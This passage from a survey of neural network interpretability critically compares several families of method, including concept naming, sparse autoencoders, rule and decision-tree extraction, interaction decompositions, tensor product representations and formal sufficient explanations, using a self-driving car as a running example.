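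In *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction*, Dalal, Das and Akkamahadevi (2026) tried to name what the neurons respond to in such patches. They used five datasets, four network designs, three depths in each network and five patch positions. Their vocabulary consisted of measurements of the patch, such as edge strength or texture coarseness. A typical term means that the response to a certain stripe pattern lies between 0.105 and 0.150, which is exact, but few farmers would find it helpful.

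The researchers kept 30% of the patches for testing. A description counted as valid if patches that fitted it activated the neuron significantly more than the rest did, with a Cliff's delta of at least 0.33. Cliff's delta is the chance that a fitting patch activates the neuron more than a non-fitting one, minus the chance of the reverse.

Of 48,013 pairs of a neuron and a type of measurement, 13,164 (27%) met this standard. The average rate was 40% in the middle layers, 27% in deeper ones and 12% in the deepest. The researchers take this to mean that deep layers become more selective and more specialized for the task. Another possible reason is that words for texture suit the middle layers, while deeper layers respond to features these words can't describe.

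Some of the pattern also comes from the experiment's design. A language model chose which measurements to test at each depth, and the two most successful kinds, edges and stripe patterns, were tested only in the middle layers. The drop is probably still real, because one family of texture measures tested at every depth fell from 55% to 47% to 34%.

The share of neurons with valid descriptions didn't follow the networks' reliance on background. The share was lowest (19%) for cassava photographs, where reliance was strong, and highest (41%) for sugarcane photographs, where it was only moderate. Dalal, Das and Akkamahadevi state that the associations they report don't establish what causes the classifiers' decisions.

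### Directions in place of neurons

If the pattern for a concept is spread over many units, a researcher can look for a direction in the space of activations, such as a concept activation vector. To find one for stripes, she trains a linear classifier to separate one layer's activations for striped pictures from its activations for random pictures. The vector is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and points towards the activations for striped pictures.

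A second step, called TCAV, estimates whether the direction matters for a label such as "zebra". For each zebra picture with activations a, the researcher moves a small distance ε along the vector v and checks whether the score for "zebra" rises:

score(a + εv) > score(a)

The result is the share of zebra pictures for which it does.

The researcher names the direction in advance by choosing the pictures, so the name's accuracy depends on those pictures. If all the striped pictures are of animals, the vector may point towards animals. The random pictures also matter, because drawing a new set moves the boundary. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) addresses this problem, which some researchers reduce by averaging the activations of the positive pictures instead of training a classifier.

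### Sparse features and their automatic labels

A concept activation vector can find only concepts that someone thought to look for. Sparse autoencoders search for directions without a list. An encoder turns a layer's activations h into a much longer list of numbers z, most of them zero, and a decoder tries to rebuild h as b + Dz. Training minimises

‖h − b − Dz‖² + λΩ(z)

where b is a fixed offset and Ω penalises having many active entries. Each column of D is a direction, and the matching entry in z shows how active that feature is for a given input. The hope is that this separates the overlapping directions described by superposition.

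The features come without names. *DECODE* (2026) reports that an autoencoder typically has 16,384 to 262,144 of them. That is too many for people to inspect, so a language model usually reads inputs that activate a feature and writes a label for it. These labels often don't accurately describe what the feature does.

A label may hold only for the kind of input the language model saw. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) cites earlier work in which text rewritten in Latin letters activated largely different features from the same language in its native script. A feature labelled with the name of a language might therefore respond to only one script. Serbian is a good test case because people write it in two.

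Features can seem meaningful even when a model has learned nothing. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, reviewed 138 studies, mostly of language models. In one comparison, features from language models with randomised weights got interpretability scores similar to those from trained models in several settings. A good average interpretability score therefore doesn't show that the features reflect anything the model learned.

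Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) found a related problem with images in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*. They studied autoencoders trained on CLIP and DINOv2, two general-purpose image networks. They matched features to attributes that people had marked in the pictures, then made pairs of pictures that differed in one attribute, such as a bird with a plain belly and the same bird with a striped one. A feature that really stands for a striped belly should become active when the stripes appear and inactive when they are removed.

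Of all the measures Klotz and colleagues evaluated, only their own matching score and this test with paired pictures reliably distinguished trained autoencoders from untrained ones. Larger autoencoders matched the marked attributes better but tended to do worse on the paired pictures. With more features, a chance match is more likely, as it is with two million Wikipedia classes. Klotz and colleagues recommend autoencoders of moderate size.

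### Present, well named or used

The three claims about the car's crosswalk unit call for different experiments.

| Claim | Experiment that supports it | Common mistake |
|---|---|---|
| The concept is present in a layer | A classifier recognises it in new pictures from the layer's activations | It recognises something that usually accompanies the concept |
| The name fits the unit | New pictures of the concept activate the unit, and pictures of similar things don't | The comparison pictures are too different |
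| The decision depends on the concept | Changing only that concept inside the network changes the decision | The change creates activity that doesn't occur naturally |

The easiest thing to show is that a layer contains information about a concept. Dalal and colleagues trained classifiers on the activations of all 64 neurons to recognise each of 69 concepts proposed by concept induction, including concepts from neuron names that had failed confirmation. All but one of the classifiers were at least 80% accurate, yet only 20 of the 50 responsive neurons had a confirmed name. A layer can therefore contain information about a concept even if no single neuron can be accurately named after it.

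Lamsiyah and colleagues consider a feature's label weakly supported if the only evidence is a selection of inputs that activate the feature. Predicting the response to new inputs is better evidence, and the strongest evidence comes from close alternatives. By this standard, the crosswalk neuron's label has moderate support. The neuron was tested on new pictures, but some of the other pictures that activated it showed roads and cars, so it may respond partly to the road. Pictures of the same streets with the crosswalk edited out would be a harder test.

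The clearest evidence that a classifier can encode something without using it comes from an experiment on skin cancer. In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on photographs of skin, then examined it with photographs to which they had added the image of a microscope lens. No training photograph contained the lens, so the classifier can't have learned to rely on it. Its early layers still encoded the lens, because the lens was in the picture, but its later layers filtered it out.

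Standard methods still gave the lens high importance scores. When the researchers added the lens mainly to pictures of melanoma, a linear classifier could predict its presence from the network's internal information about melanoma. As the correlation between the lens and melanoma rose from 0.30 to 0.94, the lens's share of the total importance rose to as much as 12%, about twice what it would be if all 18 concepts tested were equally important. Scores based on concept activation vectors also stayed high. The researchers then tested a second classifier, which had learned to rely on the lens but had been trained without time stamps. One of its concept activation vector scores for the time stamp ranged from 0.5% to 11%, depending on the set of test pictures.

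Rane and colleagues propose a remedy, ICON, which measures how much of a layer's variation each concept explains after accounting for the other concepts and the diagnosis. ICON attributed less than 1% of the variation in the last two layers to the lens. In classifiers trained with the lens visible in a growing share of melanoma images, its importance rose to 43%. ICON also measures the variation that no listed concept explains, which can indicate that a concept is missing.

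This is a better audit, but it still measures association. It also detects only linear patterns, and on simulated pictures with known answers its error in two inner layers was 0.34 and 0.22, on a scale where 0 is perfect and 1 is completely wrong. (The best competing methods scored 0.52 and 0.39.)

Showing that a decision depends on a concept requires changing the network and observing the effect. Lee and colleagues describe experiments on image-generating networks in which switching off the units associated with trees produced scenes with fewer trees. Neither of the concept-induction studies of scenes includes such a test. The names they give to neurons describe what activates each neuron, but don't show whether the classifier would choose a different scene without it.

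Interventions can mislead too. Replacing a layer's activations with an autoencoder's reconstruction also discards whatever the autoencoder failed to capture, so the answer may change for that reason. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend adding only the intended difference to the original activations:

h′ = h + D(z′ − z)

Here z′ is the edited list of features. Even then, an edit can change the answer by a route that the network doesn't normally use. In one case they describe, researchers edited along a direction that combined a part that carried the concept but had no connection to the output with a part that affected the output but was normally inactive. The edit passed the concept's signal from the first part to the second, so it changed the answer without revealing how the model usually reaches it.

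The opposite error happens when a network has a backup. If the car detects a crosswalk in two separate ways, erasing one pattern may have no effect even though the car was using it. A convincing test therefore needs several kinds of change, including edits to the picture itself. It also needs to check that edits of the same size along unrelated directions don't have the same effect.

### Do people find the names meaningful?

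The largest human study by Dalal and colleagues tested descriptions of pictures, not names of neurons. Participants saw two sets of photographs, such as bakeries and apartment buildings, and chose which of two lists of seven concepts more accurately described the difference. The lists came from people, GPT-4 or concept induction. The study covered 45 pairs of sets, and the results include 265 participants who passed attention checks.

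People's lists beat concept induction's lists in 83% of comparisons and GPT-4's lists in 69%. GPT-4's lists beat concept induction's in 63%. In the earlier study that Hitzler presents, which had 300 participants, people's lists beat concept induction's in 87% of comparisons, though concept induction's did better than partly random lists. So the descriptions from concept induction mean something to people, but are a poor substitute for what a person would write.

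One reason is that concept induction listed objects in the bakery pictures but missed the idea of a bakery. GPT-4 captured that idea, and participants preferred its suggestions even to the human list, by 63 choices to 21. For beauty salons, GPT-4 mistakenly suggested "public transport", perhaps because the object lists for the salons included terms such as "trolley car". Participants preferred concept induction for the salons, by 66 to 22.

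These preferences measure plausibility, not faithfulness. A list that describes bakeries well could be a false account of how a classifier recognises them.

The studies also can't show how many concepts people can use, because every list had seven. Dalal and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 sometimes added irrelevant concepts to reach seven, and that shorter lists might be clearer. Barbiero and colleagues only assumed their limit of nine terms, and Bogani and colleagues always used six concepts. To find the useful number, researchers would need to give people lists of different lengths and measure how well those people predict or correct a classifier's decisions.

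## Can a trained network be rewritten as rules or symbolic structures?

A name for a single neuron describes what activates it, but not how the network gets from input to decision. Researchers have therefore tried since the late 1980s to rewrite whole networks as rules. KBANN, an early system, built a network from written rules, trained it, then searched its activations for a revised set of rules.

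A network can be rewritten as a surrogate or as an exact equivalent. Extraction methods fit a surrogate to the network's outputs, but it may not reproduce all of them. An exact equivalent gives the same output as the network for every possible input.

### Rules that imitate the network

A surrogate can be short. On one credit dataset, the method in *CORTEX* (2025) produced an average of 12 rules, with about four conditions each.

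Short rules are only useful if they agree with the network, and similar accuracy doesn't show that they do. *xDNN(ASP)* (2026) treats the extracted rules' accuracy, which was close to that of the networks, as a sign of high fidelity. In one design, the network was 96.3% accurate and the rules 94%, so they disagreed on at least 2.3% of cases. If they made their mistakes on different cases, they disagreed on 9.7%.

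The choice of inputs also affects how accurate the rules are. *NeuroRule* (2026) evolves rule sets to explain a network, and its rules were less accurate when evolved on synthetic inputs alone than on real data. The suggested reason is that the method spent effort on regions where the network itself was inaccurate. A surrogate can imitate a network well on ordinary traffic and badly on strange scenes, or the reverse.

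Engineers can also check the rules against each other. *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (2025) calls a set of rules consistent if some network could obey all of them, and exhaustive if they allow at most one output for each input. "Stop for a pedestrian" and "stop for a red light" are consistent but not exhaustive, because they don't cover an empty road with a green light. Adding "otherwise go" makes them exhaustive, but they could still misdescribe how a particular car behaves.

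### Tracing decisions into a tree

*Deriving Equivalent Symbol-Based Decision Models from Feedforward Neural Networks* (Seidel and Borghoff, 2025) builds a decision tree from the activity inside a feedforward network, where activity passes only from each layer to the next. In the paper's example, a network sorts landscapes into seven types, such as swamp, forest and savannah, using temperature, altitude and humidity. Each property is treated as a role and its value as the filler of that role, so "altitude: flat" is one symbol.

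1. **Run one input.** The program records the activation of every unit.
2. **Find the units that mattered.** Starting from the last hidden layer (a layer between input and output), it multiplies each unit's activation by the weight of its connection to an output. If the product is large enough to matter, the unit becomes a step in the decision path.
3. **Work backwards.** For each unit it has kept, the program looks for units in the layer before that contributed enough. These form a smaller path inside that unit's step.
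4. **Attach the symbols.** At the first hidden layer, it labels each step with the input values that contributed enough, such as "warm".
5. **Merge.** It repeats this for other inputs and combines the paths into one tree.

Suppose a unit receives "warm", coded as 1, through a weight of 2, and "medium humidity", coded as 0.5, through a weight of 0.1. The contributions are 2 and 0.05, so the program keeps "warm" and drops the humidity. But "flat" is coded as 0, so it contributes nothing whatever its weight and would never appear in a path, even if the network would have given a different answer for a steep landscape.

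The nested paths also grow quickly. If every connection mattered in a network with three hidden layers of ten units, the path for a single decision would have 10 steps, each containing 10 smaller steps, each containing 10 more, for a total of 1,000 at the lowest level. Dropping weak connections keeps the path short, but many weak contributions can add up to a strong one.

Seidel and Borghoff call the tree equivalent to the network, but it is better understood as a record of which values contributed most to particular decisions. Their procedure doesn't guarantee equivalence. The tree covers only the inputs they traced, and they give no fixed threshold for "large enough". They also don't report how big the trees were or how often the trees agreed with the network.

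### A tree that matches exactly

*Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (2023) proves that every feedforward ReLU network has a decision tree that reproduces it exactly. In these networks, a hidden unit passes its sum forward if the sum is positive and outputs zero otherwise. Once we know which units output zero for a given input, the rest of the calculation is a single weighted sum of the inputs. The tree can therefore test the units one at a time and end in the right weighted sum.

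Take a car with a pedestrian score p and a red-light score r, both between 0 and 1. Its head has two hidden units and stops the car if the output is at least 0.5:

h₁ = max(0, p + r)

h₂ = max(0, p + r − 1)

output = h₁ − h₂

The equivalent tree first tests whether p + r is greater than 0. If not, the output is 0. If so, the tree tests whether p + r is greater than 1, and outputs 1 if it is and p + r if it isn't. Even in this tiny case, both tests use the sum of two scores, so neither corresponds to the question "Is there a pedestrian?"

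The tree can grow exponentially with the size of the network. In *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees*, Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025) give each unit its own level in the tree, so every extra hidden unit can double the number of branches. A network with hidden layers of two and three units has up to 32 combinations of units being on or off. Twenty hidden units allow more than a million combinations, and 100 allow about 10³⁰.

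Many combinations never occur, and the number that can occur depends on the number of inputs. *Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* (2023) proves that the tree grows only polynomially with the width of the layers if the number of hidden layers, inputs and outputs stays fixed. With two inputs, for example, each unit in the first layer splits a plane along a line, and 100 lines divide the plane into at most 5,051 regions. This limit helps when a controller reads only a few sensors, but a photograph has thousands of inputs, and in that many dimensions 100 units can produce all 10³⁰ combinations.

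*Oblique Decision Trees from Derivatives of ReLU Networks* (Lee and Jaakkola, 2019) uses neural networks to represent decision trees. With M neurons, its networks can represent a tree with 2^M end points, so a compact network can encode a tree too large to print.

Monke and colleagues keep the tree manageable by building only the branches that the training data reach. Their tree and the original network give the same outputs up to rounding error. They estimate that converting a network with 10,000 hidden units would take 3 to 30 minutes, compared with 6 × 10⁴⁹ years for an earlier exact method. They extrapolated these times from much smaller networks trained on simple tables of data. The conversion would also need 31 to 630 gigabytes of memory.

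This tree has at most one end point per training example. A new input can produce a pattern of active units that never occurred in the training data, and the tree then needs a new branch. If nearly every photograph had its own pattern, the tree would be little more than a list of photographs. Each test is also a weighted sum of all the inputs, which for a picture would mean thousands of pixels. Monke and colleagues acknowledge that such trees may be too complex to understand. They use the trees to calculate how much each input mattered and don't expect people to read them.

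### What a shorter account leaves out

A decision tree that matches the network on every input can still be too long to be useful to a reader. Shortening it means accepting some answers that differ from the network's or leaving some cases out.

*Bern2Edge* (2026) measures this trade on a standard set of census data, using five network designs.

| Rule sets | Test cases covered | Accuracy on covered cases |
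|---|---|---|
| Compact | 77.6–89.5% | 85.9–87.2% |
| Larger | 89.9–95.8% | 84.5–86.3% |

The larger sets cover more people but are slightly less accurate about them. The compact sets leave 10% to 22% of cases unexplained, although the network still decides them. Each rule had to cover at least five examples, so unusual cases are probably the most likely to be missing. For the car, one such case could be a police officer waving traffic through a red light, when a passenger would most want an explanation.

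Building a network that people can read directly as a formula can avoid the gap between rules and network. Łukasiewicz logic works with degrees of truth, and one version of its "or" is min(1, p + r), which is what the car's two hidden units compute. In *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* (2026), the formula matches the network exactly if every neuron meets a certain condition. Otherwise it is an approximation with a measurable error. People can therefore know how faithful the formula is. But the formula can be long, and someone has to choose this design before training, so it doesn't help with an ordinary network that already exists.

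### A decision as a sum of interactions

Quanshi Zhang's group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University rewrites the network's output for one input at a time. Li and Zhang (2023), in *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?*, divide an input into parts, such as words or regions of a picture. They hide different combinations of parts and record the output each time. The effect of a set of parts S is then

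I(S) = Σ_{T ⊆ S} (−1)^{|S|−|T|} v(T)

where v(T) is the output when only the parts in T are visible, and |S| is the number of parts in S. The alternating signs remove whatever smaller sets already account for. In the sentence "he is a green hand", the words "green" and "hand" together mean a beginner, which neither means alone. The effect of the pair measures what the network gains from seeing both.

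For the driving rule, let v be 1 for "stop" and 0 for "go".

| Visible parts | Output v | Effect I |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Pedestrian | 1 | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| Red light | 1 | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 |

With both visible, the effects add up to 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, which is the right output. The −1 cancels the double counting of two reasons that are each sufficient. A reader who didn't know this could easily take it to mean that a pedestrian at a red light is a reason to drive on.

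The formula also handles "or" inefficiently. A rule with ten alternative reasons for stopping needs 1,023 effects, each 1 or −1. *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns* (Zhang, Ren and Lou, 2026) adds a second kind of interaction, which counts when at least one of its parts is visible. "Pedestrian or red light" then needs only one effect of 1. Since many mixtures of the two kinds give the same outputs, the method searches for the one whose effects have the smallest total size.

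### How much the match proves

The original formula reproduces the output of any function at all. Ten parts give 1,024 combinations to measure and 1,024 effects to adjust, so a perfect match is guaranteed even for a network that has learned nothing. Li and Zhang recognise this problem and ask whether the effects could be a mathematical transformation without meaning. They looked for evidence that a mere transformation would be unlikely to produce:

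- **Few large effects.** Only about 20 to 80 interactions per input had an effect worth counting, meaning more than 5% of the largest one. A tic-tac-toe board with nine squares has 512 possible sets.
- **The same interactions in other inputs.** Usually, a list of 30 to 100 interactions contained more than 60% to 80% of the large ones found in inputs from one category.
- **The same interactions in other networks.** Between 50% and 95% of one network's large interactions also appeared in a second network trained on the same task, compared with less than 5% for random sets.

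The interactions transferred less well for networks trained on wrong labels or noisy inputs. When colour alone separated birds from backgrounds, the networks hardly combined parts of the picture. In all these cases the interactions' effects still added up to the output, so this property can't show that a network has learned something.

Zhang and colleagues extended the tests to larger image networks, language models with up to 14 billion parameters and a network that recognises 3D shapes. The average number of large interactions ranged from 10.2 to 79.1 per input, out of 2,048 for images and text. They kept only the 100 largest and compared their sum with the network's output for every masked version of each input. The R² was 0.997, where 1 is a perfect fit.

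Reproducing 1,024 outputs from about 100 numbers is impressive compression. The result would be more convincing if it were compared with how well ten separate effects, with no interactions, reproduce the same outputs, because the output may change fairly smoothly as parts disappear. Zhang and colleagues use such smoothness to explain why there are few interactions. They assume that the average output rises steadily, without jumps, as more parts become visible, and derive a limit on the number of large interactions. The limit also depends on how far positive and negative effects cancel out, which they measured rather than derived.

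The match across "all masked states" covers only 1,024 versions of one input. For images, the researchers divided an early layer into 25 blocks and masked combinations of the ten most active, leaving the other 15 visible. For texts, they picked ten words or phrases by hand. Each new input needs its own set of effects, but some interactions recur. A list of 100 interactions covered 83% of the large ones in photographs of people with glasses and 69% of those in 3D models of motorbikes.

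### What counts as hiding something

Every effect depends on what replaces the hidden parts. Li and Zhang used black for handwritten digits, average values for other images and tables, and the centre of the object for 3D shapes. Zhang and colleagues replaced activations in an early layer for images, and the list of numbers representing each hidden word for text.

Suppose the engineer hides a red light by painting over the lamps, and the car has learned to stop at broken traffic lights. The car now stops in all four rows of the table. The effect of the empty set becomes 1 and all the others become 0, so according to the explanation neither the pedestrian nor the red light mattered, even though the car's weights haven't changed. The explanation also depends on where the boundaries between the parts fall. If the woman on the crossing falls across two blocks, the network may appear to have learned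 an interaction between the blocks when it has only recognised one person.

Such an interaction is hardly a symbol in the ordinary sense. It picks out places in an input, and a person has to look at them and name what is there. In the 3D models, names such as "front wheel" came from human annotations. As with the grey cube in CLEVR-Hans, a block's effect doesn't show whether the network used its colour or its shape. Interactions in text come closest to symbols, because words are already symbols. Zhang and colleagues say that these interactions resemble phrases, though not always ones people would choose. They also accept that their account isn't fully equivalent to the function the network computes.

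### Roles, fillers and binding

A network that handles sentences has to keep track of how the words are arranged. "Cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" contain the same words, so a network that represented each word as a list of numbers and added the lists would give both sentences the same total.

Tensor product representations, which Paul Smolensky introduced in 1987, solve this with the roles and fillers that Seidel and Borghoff borrowed. Each filler and each role has its own list of numbers. Binding a filler to a role means multiplying every number in the filler's list by every number in the role's list.

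Let cats be (1, 0) and dogs (0, 1), and let subject be (1, 0) and object (0, 1). Binding cats to subject gives (1, 0, 0, 0), and binding dogs to object gives (0, 0, 0, 1). Leaving out the verb, the first sentence is their sum, (1, 0, 0, 1). The second sentence comes to (0, 1, 1, 0), so the two are now distinct. In general, the representation is

E = W(Σᵢ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b

where fᵢ is a filler, rᵢ is its role and ⊗ is the multiplication just described. W and b stretch and shift the result, so the structure may be there even if nobody could see it in the numbers.

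In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) tested whether ordinary networks organise information in this way without being designed to. They chose a set of roles that the network might be using and trained the equation to reproduce the network's internal activity. They then replaced that activity with the equation's output and let the rest of the network finish the task.

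The first networks tested copied, reversed or interleaved lists of up to six letters. With roles that counted each letter's position from both ends, the networks still produced the right list at least 97.3% of the time on average, in all 12 combinations of task and network type. Roles that ignored order did badly, and so did some more complicated ones. Describing each letter by its two neighbours takes 729 roles instead of 21 but worked less well, so the success was not just a matter of having more numbers to adjust.

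The most demanding tests gave GPT-OSS, a language model from OpenAI, six tasks: arithmetic, logical syllogisms, working out the result of short Python programs, and rewriting sentences in the passive, in the present tense or as questions. McCoy and colleagues replaced the model's representations of the task's input in all 25 layers. When they used roles designed for each task, accuracy stayed within 2.4 percentage points of the unmodified model's.

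They also edited single roles and fillers. Given "The economists stopped the polite tourists", they subtracted the pattern for "polite" as a description of the object and added the pattern for "polite" as a description of the subject. The model then behaved as if its input had been "The polite economists stopped the tourists". Edits that moved an adjective in this way worked 98% of the time, and the average success rate over 31 kinds of edit was 90.3%. This is better evidence than the replacement test because it shows that the model's answers depend on the individual role-filler pairs. In most cases the equation could also represent fillers in roles they had not occupied in its training data, which suggests that the networks combine roles and fillers systematically.

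### How far the equation explains a decision

Accuracy is an imperfect measure of fidelity here too. GPT-OSS answered only 76% of the syllogisms correctly, so the version with replaced activity could be about as accurate but make different mistakes. Separately, McCoy and colleagues trained a decoder to reconstruct a sentence from a language model's representation of the full stop at its end. On complex sentences, using the middle layer of GPT-OSS, the decoder was right 71% of the time with the model's own activity and 96% with the activity calculated from the equation. They take this to mean that the model follows the symbolic structure only approximately and that the equation removes the noise. That is plausible, but an explanation that leaves out the noise can't account for errors the noise causes.

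A good fit doesn't show that the network uses exactly the roles the researchers chose, because roles that count from both ends can also fit a network that counts only from the left. The equation is short, but W contains many learned numbers, so people can read the list of pairs and not the whole calculation. The pairs describe what the network has stored about its input, but McCoy and colleagues leave open how the network produces that structure and how its later parts use it to reach an answer.

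They also point out that all their tasks were fully systematic, meaning that a simple symbolic program could do each one perfectly. Most tasks with natural language also require judgements that no such program makes well. A simple program could apply the rule for stopping at a pedestrian or a red light, but it could not reliably recognise a pedestrian from pixels. The networks in these experiments received their fillers (letters, numbers and words) as input, whereas a self-driving car's network would have to learn the concept of a pedestrian before binding it to the role "on the crossing".

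## Can an explanation be proved sufficient for the decision?

A passenger who wants to know why the car stopped needs only the facts about this one crossing that made stopping certain, not a tree that covers every possible input. Formal explainability means searching for such facts and proving mathematically that they guarantee the decision.

### Facts that guarantee a decision and facts that could change it

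An abductive explanation is a minimal set of facts about an input that guarantees the decision whatever the other facts are. Let κ be the classifier and v an input with the label c. A set of features X is sufficient if

κ(x) = c for every input x that agrees with v on X.

It is an abductive explanation if removing any one feature would make it insufficient.

A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of facts that could change the decision if they alone changed. *Logic for Explainable AI* (Darwiche, 2023) calls these necessary reasons and calls the other kind sufficient reasons. The driving rule gives the following:

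| On the road | Decision | Abductive explanations | Contrastive explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian and red light | stop | {pedestrian}; {red light} | {pedestrian, red light} |
| Red light only | stop | {red light} | {red light} |
| Neither | go | {no pedestrian, no red light} | {no pedestrian}; {no red light} |

When a woman is crossing at a red light, the woman and the light are each enough to guarantee the decision, so there are two abductive explanations. There is only one contrastive explanation, which contains both facts, because both must change for the decision to change. Every abductive explanation shares at least one fact with every contrastive explanation. Otherwise, the decision could change without any change to the facts that are supposed to guarantee it. Some programs use this link to compute one kind of explanation from the other.

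Features with more than two values need more care. In an example of Darwiche's, a classifier predicts a disease for a patient who has diabetes, is overweight and has blood type A. Diabetes and type A together are sufficient for that decision, but so are diabetes and "type A or B", which reveals more about the classifier. Her weight and blood type form one contrastive explanation, but only some changes to them reverse the decision. Being underweight with type O would reverse it, while being underweight with type AB would not.

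### Dropping facts one at a time

The standard way to find an abductive explanation is to start with all the facts and try to drop each one in turn. The car's small logical head from earlier adds 6 × pedestrian, 6 × red light and −0.5 × green light, subtracts 3, and stops the car if the sum is at least zero. In this example, pedestrian and red light each score 1, and green light scores 0.

1. **Free green light.** If its score can be anything from 0 to 1, the lowest possible sum is 6 + 6 − 0.5 − 3 = 8.5. The car still stops, so green light drops out.
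2. **Free pedestrian as well.** The lowest sum is now 0 + 6 − 0.5 − 3 = 2.5. The car still stops, so pedestrian drops out.
3. **Free red light as well.** The lowest sum is −3.5, so the car could go. Red light has to stay.

The explanation is {red light}. Had the program tried red light before pedestrian, it would have found {pedestrian}.

The worst case is easy to find here because the head is one weighted sum. In a network with hidden layers, each unit may be on or off, and a solver (a program that decides whether a set of conditions can all hold at once) may have to consider a huge number of combinations. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, point out that each check is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. The procedure also needs one check per feature, and a picture has thousands of features.

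To reduce the computation, many researchers let the free pixels vary only slightly from their original values. Bassan and colleagues instead merge units that behave alike, which produces a smaller network. Its outputs are ranges that always contain the original network's outputs, so any explanation sufficient for the smaller network is also sufficient for the original. That explanation may include more pixels than necessary, so the program gradually enlarges the network until the explanation is minimal. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) presents a method that needs far fewer checks, but it applies only to networks that add up a separate function of each input. Even for these networks, the checks don't yet scale to state-of-the-art models.

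*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) drops many pixels at once. Pixels that can each be dropped alone may not be safe to drop together, just as the car can ignore the pedestrian or the red light but not both. The program therefore calculates a limit on how much a whole group of pixels could change the result. The table compares it with VeriX+, the leading earlier tool, on small networks that recognise handwritten digits or traffic signs.

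| Network | VeriX+: size | VeriX+: time | FAME: size | FAME: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 280 | 13.9 s | 225 | 8.8 s |
| Digits, convolutional | 160 | 56.7 s | 122 | 5.6 s |
| Signs, fully connected | 313 | 56.2 s | 333 | 5.3 s |
| Signs, convolutional | 338 | 185.0 s | 322 | 7.4 s |

FAME doesn't guarantee minimal sets, yet its sets were smaller on average for three of the four networks. This is possible because a set is minimal if it would stop being sufficient without any one of its members, and a quite different sufficient set may still be smaller.

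FAME also produced explanations for a small residual network with five convolutional layers, on which the exact method ran out of time or memory. FAME took about 32 minutes per picture and could free 476 of 1,024 pixels, leaving 548 in the explanation. The free pixels could change by only 2/255 of the brightness range. A passenger learns very little from a proof that barely visible changes to about half a picture don't affect the decision. If no small change anywhere can alter the decision, the explanation contains no pixels and is even less helpful.

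An explanation is more informative, and sometimes alarming, when it guarantees the decision however the rest of the input changes. Darwiche describes a network that tells 0s from 1s in pictures of 256 pixels. For one picture of a 0, three white pixels guaranteed the answer whatever the other pixels were, so the network would also call a completely white picture a 0.

### Explaining the symbols, then the pixels

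Neurosymbolic systems make the problem smaller because a solver can handle the rule and the network separately. Paul, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Explanations for Neuro-Symbolic AI*, start from the conclusion and work back:

1. Find a minimal set of symbols that forces the conclusion under the rule.
2. For each of those symbols, find a minimal set of pixels that forces the network to output it.

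In one example, a system reads two handwritten binary numbers, 000 and 101, and must decide whether the first is greater. The leading digits are enough to prove that it isn't, because a three-digit binary number starting with 0 is at most 3 and one starting with 1 is at least 4, so the other four digits need no explanation.

They tested the method on six tasks, using a laptop. The table gives averages for three of them. Two check whether a string of handwritten digits fits a pattern, and the third finds the length of the shortest path past ghosts in a five-by-five grid. In the last column, each free pixel's value could change by at most 30% of its range (20% for the grid task).

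| Task | Pixels in input | Digits or cells that needed explaining | Pixels kept, any change elsewhere | Pixels kept, limited change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern in 6 digits | 4,704 | 23% | 571 (50 s) | 328 (48 s) |
| Pattern in 10 digits | 7,840 | 31% | 1,422 (2 min 42 s) | 742 (2 min 18 s) |
| Path through grid | 10,000 | 18% | 1,617 (8 min 13 s) | 1,033 (10 min 4 s) |

Most of the saving comes from the small networks this design allows. In the number-comparison task, the network that reads a digit had two hidden layers of ten units each. A purely neural system of similar accuracy had layers of up to 7,500 units and was too large for the solver. Paul and colleagues could explain the purely neural systems only with SHAP, whose estimates don't prove that an explanation is sufficient. Its explanations covered about 60% of the pixels. When they applied SHAP to the whole neurosymbolic system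 for the grid, one explanation took nearly 21 hours.

The method assumes that the neural inputs are independent, so that each symbol comes from its own image. A car that reads both "pedestrian" and "red light" from one photograph breaks this assumption. Combining the two sets of pixels would still guarantee the decision, but might include more pixels than necessary.

Paul and colleagues state that with independent inputs the combined explanation is always minimal. This holds for binary digits, but not for symbols with more than two values. Suppose a separate camera reads the traffic light as red, amber or green, and the car must stop for red or amber. The second step fixes enough pixels to guarantee "red", but fixing fewer might guarantee "red or amber", which is enough for the car to stop. The grid could have the same problem, because its cells can be of four kinds.

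The order in which the program tries to drop pixels also affects which ones remain in the explanation. If it starts at the top of the picture, the surviving pixels are mostly at the bottom. Paul and colleagues start with dark pixels and those near the edges, because the digits and figures are bright and central. Their explanations look more sensible partly because this order tends to keep the pixels a person would expect. Looking sensible therefore doesn't show that the network relies on those pixels more than on another sufficient set.

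### Using the activity inside the network

*Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification* (2025) describes a method whose explanations can express relations between features, such as "the two scores add up to more than 1", which a set of fixed pixels can't. A solver proves that the given input can't receive any other label, and the method extracts from the proof a more general condition that still rules out the other labels. But its running time rose steeply as networks got deeper.

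Kolárik, Labbaf and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, speed this up by recording which units are on and which are off for the given input. They can have the solver try those states first, or fix the units in those states and add the matching conditions to the explanation. Fixing every unit amounts to following one branch of the exact decision tree described earlier.

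For example, the car's two-unit head computes max(0, p + r) − max(0, p + r − 1), where p is the pedestrian score and r is the red-light score, and stops the car if the result is at least 0.5. When both scores are 1, both units are on. They stay on whenever p + r > 1, and the output is then always 1, so "p + r > 1" is a proved explanation of the stop. It is narrower than necessary, because the car stops whenever p + r is at least 0.5.

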